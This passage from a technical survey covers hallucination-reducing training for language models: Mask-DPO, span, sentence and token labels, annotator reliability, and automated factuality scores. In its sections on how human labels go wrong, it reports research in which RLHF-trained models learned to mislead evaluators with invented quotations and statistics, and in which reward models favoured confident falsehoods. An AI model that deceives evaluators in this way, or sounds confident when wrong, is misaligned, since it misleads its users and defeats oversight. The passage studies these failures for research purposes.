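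$$h(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i,$$

where $s_{<i}$ stands for the sentences before $s_i$, and $h_i$ is the log-ratio of sentence $i$.

The DPO loss falls when any $h_i$ rises in the chosen answer or falls in the rejected one, whether or not that sentence is true. Training therefore reinforces false sentences in chosen answers and suppresses true ones in rejected answers.

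These mistakes partly cancel out over many pairs. If chosen answers contain fewer errors than rejected ones, training lowers the probability of errors more often than it raises it, which is presumably why plain DPO reduces hallucination at all. But much of each update is still wasted or harmful.

### Error spans and a reward for each type

An early remedy came from Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. Their method, Fine-Grained RLHF, replaces the single reward for an answer with rewards for its parts. Annotators read a question, some Wikipedia passages and one answer, and marked three types of error:

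- irrelevance, repetition or incoherence;
- facts that the passages contradict or do not support;
- missing information, which they judged for the answer as a whole.

Wu and colleagues trained three reward models. The relevance model scored every sub-sentence (a stretch of text between commas or semicolons), the factual model scored every sentence, and the completeness model scored the whole answer.

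In one of their examples, a model writes that water takes longer to boil at high altitudes, then explains in a second sentence that water boils at a lower temperature there. The factual reward model gives −0.5 after the first sentence and +0.5 after the second. Ordinary RLHF gives a single reward of −0.35 at the end, without showing which sentence caused it.

The experiments used T5-large, a small model by current standards. The factual reward model classified 74.9% of sentences as free of factual errors before reinforcement learning, 78.1% after ordinary RLHF and 81.6% after Fine-Grained RLHF. This model had also guided the training, so it is not an independent measure, but human annotators found the same order. In overall comparisons on 200 questions, they narrowly favoured Fine-Grained RLHF, preferring its answers in 30.5% of cases and those from ordinary RLHF in 24.5%.

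With separate rewards, researchers can also see what each one contributes. Without the factual reward, the model tended to answer directly, ignore the passages and hallucinate. Without the relevance reward, it copied so much from the passages that its answers grew by about three quarters.

Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, sorted errors into six types. Two of these need only a small correction: a wrong entity, such as giving Lionel Messi's birthday as 12 June instead of 24 June, and a wrong relation, such as writing that Messi acquired the football club PSG. The other four are sentences that the evidence contradicts outright, invented things, subjective statements and unverifiable statements. Correcting these often requires deleting a sentence or a large part of it. Wrong entities made up 48.3% of the errors that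 annotators found, so labelling a few words suits about half of the errors, but many of the others need a label on a whole sentence or a large part of one.

### A label for each sentence

Sentence labels are coarser than spans but easier to define. For *ANAH*, Ji, Gu and colleagues (2024) compared each sentence of an answer with a reference document and gave it one of four labels. GPT-4 drafted the labels and human annotators corrected them. One question asked about Omar Khayyam's contributions to mathematics, and the answer had four sentences:

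| Content of the sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| He was a mathematician and poet, best known for algebra and geometry. | No hallucination |
| He wrote a book called "Treatise on the Circumference of a Circle". | Contradictory |
| He is known for work on the theory of numbers and on the decimal system. | Unverifiable |
| The writer hopes that the reply is helpful. | No fact |

The third sentence shows the weakness of labelling whole sentences. The document supports the part about numbers, and the annotators' correction deletes only the part about the decimal system, but the label covers both. Min and colleagues found that such mixed sentences are common in biographies written by ChatGPT.

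Human labels of this kind were too slow to produce in bulk, so *ANAH-v2* (Gu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to assign them. The model's labels matched the human-checked ones for 89.55% of test sentences. The scoring counts "no fact" sentences as free of hallucination, so polite filler can slightly improve an answer's score.

### The Mask-DPO loss

Mask-DPO uses these sentence labels to remove the misleading terms from the DPO loss. It works as follows:

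1. The model being trained writes several answers to each question, which worked better than taking answers from another model.
2. ANAH-v2 labels each sentence. Let $a_i = 0$ if sentence $i$ is free of hallucination and $a_i = 1$ if it is not.
3. The answer with the highest share of correct sentences becomes the chosen one, and the answer with the lowest share becomes the rejected one. Gu and colleagues discard a pair if the chosen answer has no correct sentence or the rejected answer has no wrong one.
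4. The loss includes only the correct sentences of the chosen answer and the wrong sentences of the rejected answer.

In symbols, the two masked sums are

$$M_w = \sum_{i \in y_w,\; a_i = 0} h_i, \qquad M_l = \sum_{j \in y_l,\; a_j = 1} h_j,$$

and they take the place of $h(y_w)$ and $h(y_l)$ in the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Mask\text{-}DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[M_w - M_l]\big)\Big].$$

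Here is an invented pair about Khayyam, with log-ratios from some point during training:

| Answer | Sentence | Correct? | Log-ratio $h_i$ | Counted by Mask-DPO? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | He was born in Nishapur. | Yes | +0.6 | Yes |
| Chosen | He solved cubic equations using conic sections. | Yes | +0.9 | Yes |
| Chosen | He invented the decimal system. | No | +0.5 | No |
| Rejected | He wrote poetry in Persian. | Yes | −0.8 | No |
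| Rejected | He was born in Baghdad. | No | −1.2 | Yes |
| Rejected | He never studied mathematics. | No | −1.0 | Yes |

Plain DPO adds up all the terms, giving 2.0 for the chosen answer and −3.0 for the rejected one, a gap of 5.0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47. But 1.3 points of that gap come from the model making the false sentence about the decimal system more probable and the true one about poetry less probable.

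Mask-DPO leaves both sentences out. $M_w$ is 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 and $M_l$ is −1.2 − 1.0 = −2.2, so the gap is 3.7, the margin 0.37 and the loss 0.53. The next update directly adjusts the probabilities of the four counted sentences, but not those of the other two.

The mask only makes training ignore a misleading sentence, so nothing in this pair discourages the claim about the decimal system. A masked sentence also stays in the context for later sentences, so the model may learn to write a true sentence after a false one. If a wrong sentence in a rejected answer is partly true, training still suppresses the true part.

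Gu and colleagues tested the mask on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another open model. They trained the model on 8,046 questions and tested it on 177 about other topics.

| | Correct sentences (ANAH-v2) | FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.19% | 19.43% |
| DPO without the mask | 68.44% | 23.43% |
| DPO with the mask | 77.53% | 25.56% |

The first column needs caution because ANAH-v2 also labelled the training data. A model trained on a labeller's judgements may learn the labeller's errors as well as the facts. Under FActScore, which was not used in training, the mask adds 2.1 points instead of 9.1. The two scales are not directly comparable, but on both the mask adds about half as much again as plain DPO had gained. The mask therefore probably helps, even if 77.53% overstates how factual the model became.

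After Mask-DPO training, supported claims per answer on FActScore barely changed, from 5.95 to 5.90, while unsupported claims fell from 21.29 to 18.59. The model improved mostly by leaving out errors, and some of the improvement carried over to biographies.

The results depended on the labeller as well as the unit labelled. When Gu and colleagues built the preference pairs with FActScore, as Tian and colleagues had, 56.83% of sentences were correct and the FActScore was 22.67%. Both figures were lower than those for plain DPO with pairs built by ANAH-v2.

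### Labels for single words

Words are the finest unit that annotators commonly mark. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had annotators highlight hallucinated words in nearly 18,000 answers based on supplied material. One passage recommended 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, with the best pictures between 24 and 30 weeks. A model advised scheduling one "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", and annotators highlighted that whole phrase. They could have marked just the numbers or just "for the best pictures", since the error lies in joining the two.

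Li and colleagues use word-level labels in online reinforcement learning. A language model extracts the claims from an answer, checks them against the evidence and picks out the smallest wrong part of each unsupported claim. For example, if only the figure is wrong in "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", only "11.4%" gets a penalty.

Each wrong token receives −1, which lowers its probability. Each token in a supported claim receives $N^-/N^+$, where $N^-$ is the number of wrong tokens in the answer and $N^+$ the number of supported ones. Other tokens receive nothing. With 3 wrong tokens and 60 supported ones, each supported token receives +0.05, so the values sum to zero. This balance is meant to prevent two side effects. Penalties alone can teach a model to write less, and a fixed reward for every supported token can teach it to pad its answers.

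The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on the finance questions. Informativeness measures how well an answer keeps the information in the untrained model's answer, and the last column is the product of the first two.

| What the penalty or reward applies to | Answers without hallucination | Informativeness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer, pass or fail | 90.2% | 39.1% | 35.3 |
| Whole answer, by share of correct claims | 91.7% | 51.1% | 46.9 |
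| Whole wrong claim, with balancing | 82.4% | 46.8% | 38.6 |
| Only the wrong words, with balancing | 92.5% | 57.9% | 53.6 |

Marking only the wrong words gave the best result, but smaller units were not always better. Penalizing whole claims did worse than rewarding whole answers by their share of correct claims. How training uses the labels also matters. When Li and colleagues kept the word-level penalties but removed the compensating reward, the combined score fell to 28.2.

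Word-level labels also have to be accurate. The combined score fell from 53.6 to 48.7 when Li and colleagues let 20% of the wrong tokens escape the penalty, and to 33.2 when they marked 20% of the supported tokens as wrong. The two drops are not directly comparable, because supported tokens are far more numerous and the second test therefore created many more bad labels. But the second kind of mistake does occur in automatic labelling. In a human check of 90 samples, about 19% of the claims that the automatic labeller had flagged as hallucinations were supported.

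*Beyond Math and Code* (2026) compromises by giving each token a reward for the whole answer plus a reward for the sentence it belongs to.

In *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) at the University of Southern California train a model on labelled tokens instead of preference pairs. They use passages into which Mishra and colleagues had ChatGPT and GPT-4 insert errors. The positions of the errors are known, so every token can be labelled "good" or "bad" without human annotation. The model reads a document and a summary and learns to predict each token's label. Huang and colleagues then remove the part that makes these predictions, keep the other changes to the model and let it write normally. The model is less likely to write errors because it has learned to recognize them.

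They tested the method on summaries from 11 datasets that were not part of the training. An automatic checker scored how well the source documents supported the summaries, with 100 as the maximum:

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a label for each token | 87.3 | 86.2 | 84.0 |
| Predicting one label for the whole summary | 84.3 | 81.4 | 81.6 |
| DPO | 84.7 | 85.6 | 81.2 |

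The first two rows come closest to testing the unit of labelling directly, and token labels lead by 2.4 to 4.8 points. Their lead over DPO is only 0.6 points on Llama, where another token-level method, which directly lowers the probability of bad tokens, scored highest at 86.6. On test data similar to the training data, DPO beat token labels on Gemma by 84.8 to 81.2. A token-by-token version of DPO scored below plain DPO on all three models in the 11-dataset test, so a finer unit does not help every training method.

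The labels may not explain all of the gain on Qwen either. When Huang and colleagues assigned the labels at random, Qwen still improved on its starting point, while Llama and Gemma got substantially worse. The inserted errors are also much denser than natural ones. About a third of the training tokens were bad, compared with under 3% in the finance answers.

### Cost, speed and agreement

Finer labels need not cost more to collect. Wu and colleagues paid annotators the same for marking the errors in one answer as for giving preferences among four, and found that both tasks took about six minutes per question.

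| Study | What annotators provided | Time and pay | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Preferences among four answers | 6 minutes, $1.65 per question | Lower than for marked errors |
| Wu and colleagues | Error spans of three types | 6 minutes, $1.65 per answer | 92% on whether a sentence has a factual error |
| Mishra and colleagues | Error spans of six types | 10 minutes, $3.50 per answer | 75.1% on whether a sentence has an error, 60.3% on its exact type |
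| Ji and colleagues | Sentence labels with evidence and corrections | 20 minutes per answer without a machine's draft | – |
| Niu and colleagues | Hallucinated words of four types | $25 an hour | 91.8% on whole answers, 78.8% on spans |

The tasks differ too much to rank their prices. For example, Wu and colleagues' annotators were given the relevant passages and answers of around a hundred words, while Mishra and colleagues' annotators checked answers against the web. Checking single claims costs a similar amount, about four dollars per biography in Min and colleagues' study.

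Agreement tends to fall as the unit shrinks. Niu and colleagues' two figures show this most clearly because they come from the same annotators and answers. Two people can agree that an answer contains a hallucination while pointing to different words. Wu and colleagues found little agreement on the exact boundaries of errors, so they converted the highlighted spans into labels for sentences and sub-sentences before training. Letting annotators highlight errors but training on larger units, where they agree more, seems a sensible default for human labels.

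Annotators can still disagree about larger units of text if the question is vague. Wu and colleagues' annotators agreed more on each specific kind of error than on which answer was better overall. Similarly, the reward model trained on overall preferences picked the preferred answer in 57.2% of new pairs, where guessing would give 50%, while the completeness model was right in 70.9% of completeness comparisons.

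Even sentence labels usually need checking by a second annotator. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), individual annotators reached an accuracy of about 77% after two rounds of training. When two of them agreed, their label was right 89% of the time.

Some researchers instead improve whole-answer labels. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) adds a yes-or-no factuality label to each answer, reverses preferences that conflict with these labels, and gives more weight to differences in correctness. This takes less work than labelling every sentence and corrects pairs in which annotators chose a fluent but false answer. It doesn't correct errors within a chosen answer, so it is best suited to short answers that make only one claim.

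## How human labels go wrong and how to check them

Two annotators can agree on a label because both missed the same error. Factual errors are easy to miss because a sentence with a wrong date reads as smoothly as one with the right date, and a hurried annotator may skip the search needed to find the error. Annotators who skip the search tend to judge the answer by how confident it sounds.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

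In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how an answer's tone affects the errors people find in it. They had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and varied the tone with an instruction that annotators never saw. One version of the instruction was to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Crowdworkers then marked which answers contained errors of various kinds, with guidelines to check Wikipedia or Google for factual errors. The researchers also carefully marked a sample of 300 answers themselves, and these are the expert judgements in the table.

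| Tone | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the answers became more assertive, experts found more errors in them while crowdworkers found fewer. If the experts' rates hold for all the answers, crowdworkers missed at least 43% of the faulty answers in the cautious group, 79% in the group with no instruction and 91% in the assertive group.

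The expert figures are rough, since they rest on about 60 answers per tone and come from the people who proposed the hypothesis. The instructions also changed more than tone, because cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong, and the models refused more often (Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of these figures). None of this explains why crowdworkers found errors in only 2.2% of the assertive answers when experts found them in 24.6%. Pay may explain some of the gap. Crowdworkers earned 60 pence for checking two answers for seven kinds of error, and median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes per pair.

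### How a reward model learns to value confidence

A second group of crowdworkers rated the same answers for overall quality, and a third rated their assertiveness. The two ratings correlated at 0.68. In an earlier part of the study, a factual error lowered the overall score much less than a refusal did.

A reward model trained on such judgements can predict which answer annotators preferred by learning which claims are true, which takes a great deal of knowledge, or by learning which answer sounds more confident, which is often clear from the first few words. If annotators miss most of the errors in confident answers, confidence predicts their labels well, so training raises the scores of confident answers. RLHF then makes the language model sound more confident, including when it is wrong. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than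 the other models at the same level of quality, but this is only weak evidence because the models differed in many other ways.

Better evidence comes from reward models themselves. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models the same answers starting either with "The answer is" or with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer hedged. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. Fein and colleagues reduced the bias by removing the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates hedged from direct answers. Their tests don't show where the bias came from. It could come from annotators who prefer direct answers, even if those annotators catch every error.

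### Training that makes errors harder to find

A model trained on flawed judgements might also learn to make errors that are harder for people to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

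For the questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For the programs, they rewarded those that passed the two simplest tests, which is roughly what people check. After the model was trained, 35 evaluators hired online judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and could see the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements.

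| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after the models were trained. In all three cases, they approved more outputs after training, although the outputs were hardly more often correct. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, because evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs. The trained models invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and argued for wrong answers more consistently. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models misled people far less.

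In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what caused these results. They found that the training code had cut the passages so short that, for 86–88% of the questions, the model no longer had enough information to answer. It therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward models, which never saw the passage, could not have recognised a correct answer. When they restored the full passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original set-up had shown no gain. But they reran only the general-preferences version and did not repeat the human evaluation.

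The evaluators did make these mistakes, so the study still shows how badly people judge persuasive wrong answers when they have three minutes to check them. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such answers. However, its flawed set-up resembles a common one in training against hallucination, because reward models that score answers from memory usually are not given evidence either.

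### One annotator misses most errors

Expertise improves labels less than one might hope. For *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected chatbots' answers to medical questions. Medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers marked the sections that contained errors, and GPT-5 then looked for errors they had missed. Finally, medical experts and fact-checkers ruled on the sections where these judgements conflicted.

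A single first-round annotator caught only about 20% of the sections that the rulings identified as faulty. All three groups did poorly, including the medical professionals. GPT-5 caught 71% of the sections that the medical experts ruled faulty and 80% of those that the fact-checkers did, but the sections they reviewed were chosen partly on the basis of its suggestions. It also missed some errors that annotators had caught. In a different dataset, from *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), expert review of a model's suggestions raised the number of recorded errors from 1,627 to 2,131.

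Pairs of first-round annotators agreed 85% of the time, but mostly that a section had no error. By Cecil and Freedman's counts, when one annotator marked an error, a second marked the same section only about 23% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.15. Among the final reviewers, two medical experts agreed on 81% of the disputed sections they both saw, and two fact-checkers agreed on 67%.

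Annotators also missed errors when they judged whole answers. Of the answers they rated fully accurate, most of those with three or more sections had at least one faulty section. A preference pair built on such ratings could easily have the wrong answer as "chosen".

Annotators agree more when they have something definite to check against. For *HalluVerse25* (2025), they compared a sentence with an edited copy and judged whether the edit had introduced a hallucination. For *MEMERAG* (2025), they checked sentences against retrieved passages, following a flow chart with a "challenging to determine" option. For *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), they could consult verified answers and supporting evidence.

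| Study | What annotators had | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cecil and Freedman | Their own knowledge and sources they found | 0.15 (Krippendorff's alpha) |
| Hosking and colleagues | Web search | 0.64 (Gwet's AC1) |
| *HalluVerse25* | The original sentence | 0.72–0.81 (Cohen's kappa) |
| *MEMERAG* | Retrieved passages and a flow chart | 0.81 (Gwet's AC1) |
| *Halluscoring 2026* | Verified answers and evidence | 0.94–0.98 (Cohen's kappa) |

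The coefficients are not interchangeable. AC1, for example, is usually higher than the other two when one label is much more common. But the values vary too widely for the choice of coefficient to explain, and the most obvious difference between the top and bottom rows is whether annotators were given evidence.

### Help from search and AI models

If evidence helps, an AI model could find it for the annotator. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model. Unaided crowdworkers judged 75.1% of them correctly, and an AI fact-checker with web search judged 87.7% correctly. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, so a person who always deferred to it would do badly on them.

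Showing people only the search results and selected quotations worked best. When the fact-checker's verdict was right, people's accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 71.3% without help. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, so the evidence did no harm. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided annotators when it was wrong. Overall, this extra information brought no significant gain.

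The benefit also faded with practice. In a later round, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. The full output, with verdicts and confidence scores, now lowered accuracy on the hard sentences.

An explanation can also discourage people from checking. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 crowdworkers judged claims with an AI system's help and could open the evidence behind its verdict. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which includes the experiment as a chapter, they opened the evidence less often when the system explained its verdict in ordinary prose. They returned to the evidence when the explanation seemed weak.

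Citations in the answer itself can mislead in a similar way. *Search Arena* (2025) estimated how citations affected users' choices between answers from models with web search. Citations that supported the claim beside them had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so users rewarded both almost equally. Annotators may be more careful than ordinary users. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), human judges preferred answers with fewer citations. They also penalised mismatches between in-text citations and the reference list, though a judge can spot these without opening any of the sources.

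### What mislabelling does to the preference signal

Suppose that annotators who made no mistakes would prefer the better answer with probability $p$, and that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all labels, chosen at random, point the wrong way. The better answer is then "chosen" with probability

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac12\right).$$

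Each wrong label does double damage, because it removes a vote for the better answer and adds one for the worse. For an answer with a true lead of two points under the Bradley-Terry model, the effect is:

| Labels that point the wrong way | How often the better answer is "chosen" | Lead that a reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.4 |
| 20% | 73% | 1.0 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.3 |

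A mislabelling rate $\varepsilon$ of 20% therefore halves the lead. The two answers stay in the same order as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 50%, which fits the finding in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) that flipped labels lower a reward model's confidence well before they lower its accuracy. More data can make up for some of the loss. When two answers are close in quality, detecting the difference takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs, which is 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

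Wrong labels also hurt DPO. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) flipped labels in general preference data. In one set of results, the trained model beat the model it started from 85.4% of the time with no flips, 80.4% with 20% flipped and 69.8% with 40% flipped. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that 5–20% of human preference labels are usually flipped. The rate could well be higher for pairs that differ only in a buried factual error.

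Labelling mistakes do more harm when they consistently favour one kind of answer than when they are random. Suppose each of 1,000 pairs has one true answer and one false one, and the false answer is the more confident in exactly half of them, so that confidence is unrelated to truth. If annotators mislabel 200 pairs at random, they still prefer the confident answer about 500 times. But if all 200 mistakes are confident falsehoods that they accepted, they prefer the confident answer 700 times, counting those 200 pairs and the 500 in which the confident answer was true. The mislabelling rate is 20% in both cases, but in the second, a reward model that could detect only tone would score the confident answer about 0.85 points higher. Collecting more pairs from the same annotators would only make the model learn this preference more reliably.

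This limits what a correction for random noise can do. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), for example, adjusts the loss for a flip rate that it assumes is known. Similarly, *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* reports that label noise significantly harms hallucination detectors when the noise depends on an example's content rather than occurring at random.

### Checks that a project can run

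*Hidden items with known answers* catch annotators who are careless, absent or unable to do the task. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowdworkers passed a simple attention check. Two AI models also passed it, so a pass does not prove that a person did the work. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same short survey on two crowdwork sites, with about 50 participants on each, and flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk as probable AI users.

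Attentive annotators can still miss factual errors. Hosking and colleagues mixed in answers to the wrong prompt, and annotators rated these lower more than 97% of the time, yet the same kind of workforce missed most factual errors. Hidden items for this work therefore need real factual errors, preferably ones that models made naturally, because errors produced on request can be much easier to detect. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, a trained detector scored 99.6% on hallucinations that a model had produced on request, but only 66–69% on natural ones. Projects should also score errors caught separately from overall accuracy, because if 10% of the items contain an error, an annotator who never marks one is right 90% of the time.

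When annotators have an AI assistant, some hidden items can include a wrong suggestion from it. *EduPanel* (2026) used this design with experts who rated teaching videos. They first rated without help, then saw AI scores, 26 of which the researchers had altered. The experts knew the assistant could be wrong but not that some scores had been altered.

*Double labelling* catches slips and vague instructions, but how well it works depends on how the labels are combined. Majority voting raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6% in Jain and colleagues' study, where most annotators were right on most sentences. When most annotators miss an error, though, majority voting can make the labels worse by overruling anyone who caught it. If three annotators each have an independent 20% chance of catching an error, at least one of them will catch it 49% of the time, but a majority will do so only 10% of the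 time. For errors that are hard to spot, it is therefore better to send a reviewer anything that even one annotator flags. Double labelling cannot catch an error that every annotator misses, which happens more often when they all trust confident prose.

*Expert audits* can catch those errors, provided that the experts also review items on which annotators agreed. A random sample is best because it gives an estimate of $\varepsilon$ for the calculation above. If experts overturn 30 of 200 labels, the mislabelling rate is about 15%, with a margin of error of five percentage points. Experts should judge each item before they see its original label, and at least some items need two experts because experts often disagree. Skipping the audit can also distort an evaluation. When Cecil and Freedman used only the labels on which all first-round annotators agreed, just 2% of the errors that GPT-5 reported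 seemed genuine. After expert review, the figure was 90%. Without that review, a team might have rejected its best error-finder. An audit can also show whether automatic repair of suspect pairs, which a later section covers, fixes more labels than it breaks.

*Required evidence quotations* catch verdicts based on impression. The annotator has to paste the passage that supports or contradicts each claim, and a second person can check the claim against it in seconds. One source per answer is probably not enough, since Cecil and Freedman asked their students and AI researchers for at least one and both groups still missed most errors. An annotator can also pick a convenient passage or an unreliable site. No passage can prove that a claim has no support anywhere, so a record of the searches is a reasonable substitute for an "unsupported" verdict's quotation.

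To isolate the effect of tone, which none of these checks does, a project can *compare confident and hedged versions* of the same answer, using openings like those of Fein and colleagues, and show each annotator only one version. Both versions make the same claim, so annotators should judge its truth the same way. If they catch 60% of false claims with a hedge but only 30% without one, the difference directly measures the bias. The project can then compare this difference across groups of annotators or before and after changing the instructions.

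The comparison needs true claims as well as false ones, because an annotator who rejects every hedged claim would score very well on a test with only false claims. People can learn to distrust the hedge itself. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), hedging only an AI model's wrong statements cut acceptance of them from 59% to 34%. When hedges were placed according to the model's own uncertainty, some were on correct statements, and acceptance of those fell from 87% to 49%, though the results for that version were not statistically significant.

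## Labels made by machines

Tian and colleagues avoided human labels, citing the time and money they take. In the work behind FActScore, professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes to check one model-written biography, and checking 505 of them cost about $2,000. At those rates, checking the 2,960 biographies in Tian and colleagues' own training set would have taken 444 hours and cost nearly $12,000. Later methods use far more answers. One from 2025 samples 30 answers to each of 2,097 prompts, and checking them all by hand at four dollars each would cost about $250,000. Training also changes the model, so its new answers need new labels.

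Because crowdworkers miss many errors, researchers now mostly use programs to label long answers. The program usually compares the answer with a reference text, the user's document or the model's other answers. For image descriptions, it can compare the description with an object detector's list of what the picture contains.

### Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality

Much of this work goes back to two scores that Tian and colleagues tried in 2023. For both scores, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, first splits an answer into claims.

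The reference-based score is FActScore, with a version of Llama-1-7B fine-tuned for fact-checking as the judge of each claim.

The confidence-based score needs no reference text:

1. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question. "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?"
2. Llama-1-7B answers the question 20 times, with some randomness.
3. A program groups answers that use the same words, ignoring common ones such as "the".
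4. The claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group. The whole answer's score is the average over its claims.

A claim can score badly because the question is vague. For example, "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" might get "cello" half the time and "basketball" the other half.

This method relies on *calibration*, meaning that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. But it never compares the 20 answers with the claim. If a biography calls Ma a flautist and the model answers "cello" 19 times out of 20, the false claim scores 0.95. The score therefore measures whether a biography keeps to what the model knows about, which is related to accuracy but different from it.

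To form preference pairs, Tian and colleagues compared every two answers to a prompt, marked the higher-scoring one "chosen" and dropped ties. They built two datasets:

| | Topics for training and testing | Prompts per topic | Answers per prompt | Most training pairs possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 296 and 59 well-known people | 1 | 10 | 13,320 |
| Medical questions | 150 and 50 common conditions | 6 | 6 | 13,500 |

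Llama-1-7B generated all the answers. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned each model on these answers, then trained it with DPO. The next table gives the average number of correct and incorrect claims per answer, as counted by FActScore. For medical questions, correct claims counted only if they were also relevant.

| | Biographies: correct | Biographies: incorrect | Medical: correct | Medical: incorrect |
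|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, before DPO | 13.78 | 12.16 | 10.75 | 6.31 |
| Llama-1, reference-based labels | 14.81 | 3.75 | 10.88 | 4.50 |
| Llama-1, confidence-based labels | 10.59 | 2.94 | 12.31 | 6.88 |
| Llama-2, before DPO | 12.19 | 5.19 | 11.75 | 6.75 |
| Llama-2, reference-based labels | 17.06 | 2.00 | 12.53 | 3.47 |
| Llama-2, confidence-based labels | 11.31 | 2.06 | 11.41 | 4.80 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 19.03 | 6.41 | 9.63 | 5.50 |

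Training with reference-based labels increased the number of correct claims and reduced the number of incorrect ones in all four comparisons. Confidence-based labels reduced errors in biographies about as much, but they also reduced the number of correct claims. On medical questions, Llama-1 made slightly more errors after training with confidence-based labels than before.

The paper's main result is that Llama-2 trained on reference-based labels had an error rate 58% lower for biographies and 40% lower for medical questions than Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had trained with ordinary RLHF. Llama-2-Chat is a different starting point, and its biographies contained more correct claims as well as more errors. The gains were smaller but still useful when Tian and colleagues trained Llama-2-Chat itself on reference-based labels. The share of correct claims rose from 74.8% to 83.1% for biographies and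 from 63.6% to 68.2% for medical questions.

The trained models also wrote in a plainer, less conversational style. They still made mistakes, such as a biography that credited Greta Gerwig with an Oscar nomination for acting in *Lady Bird*, which she directed but did not appear in.

In a side experiment, Tian and colleagues replaced the simple word matching in step 3 with GPT-3.5, which can recognise that two differently worded answers mean the same thing, but the share of correct claims in biographies fell from 84.0% to 79.4%. They suspect that word matching always errs by overstating agreement, while GPT-3.5 errs in both directions. A constant bias does little harm when labelling preference pairs because it raises both of the scores being compared.

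### When the reference text misleads

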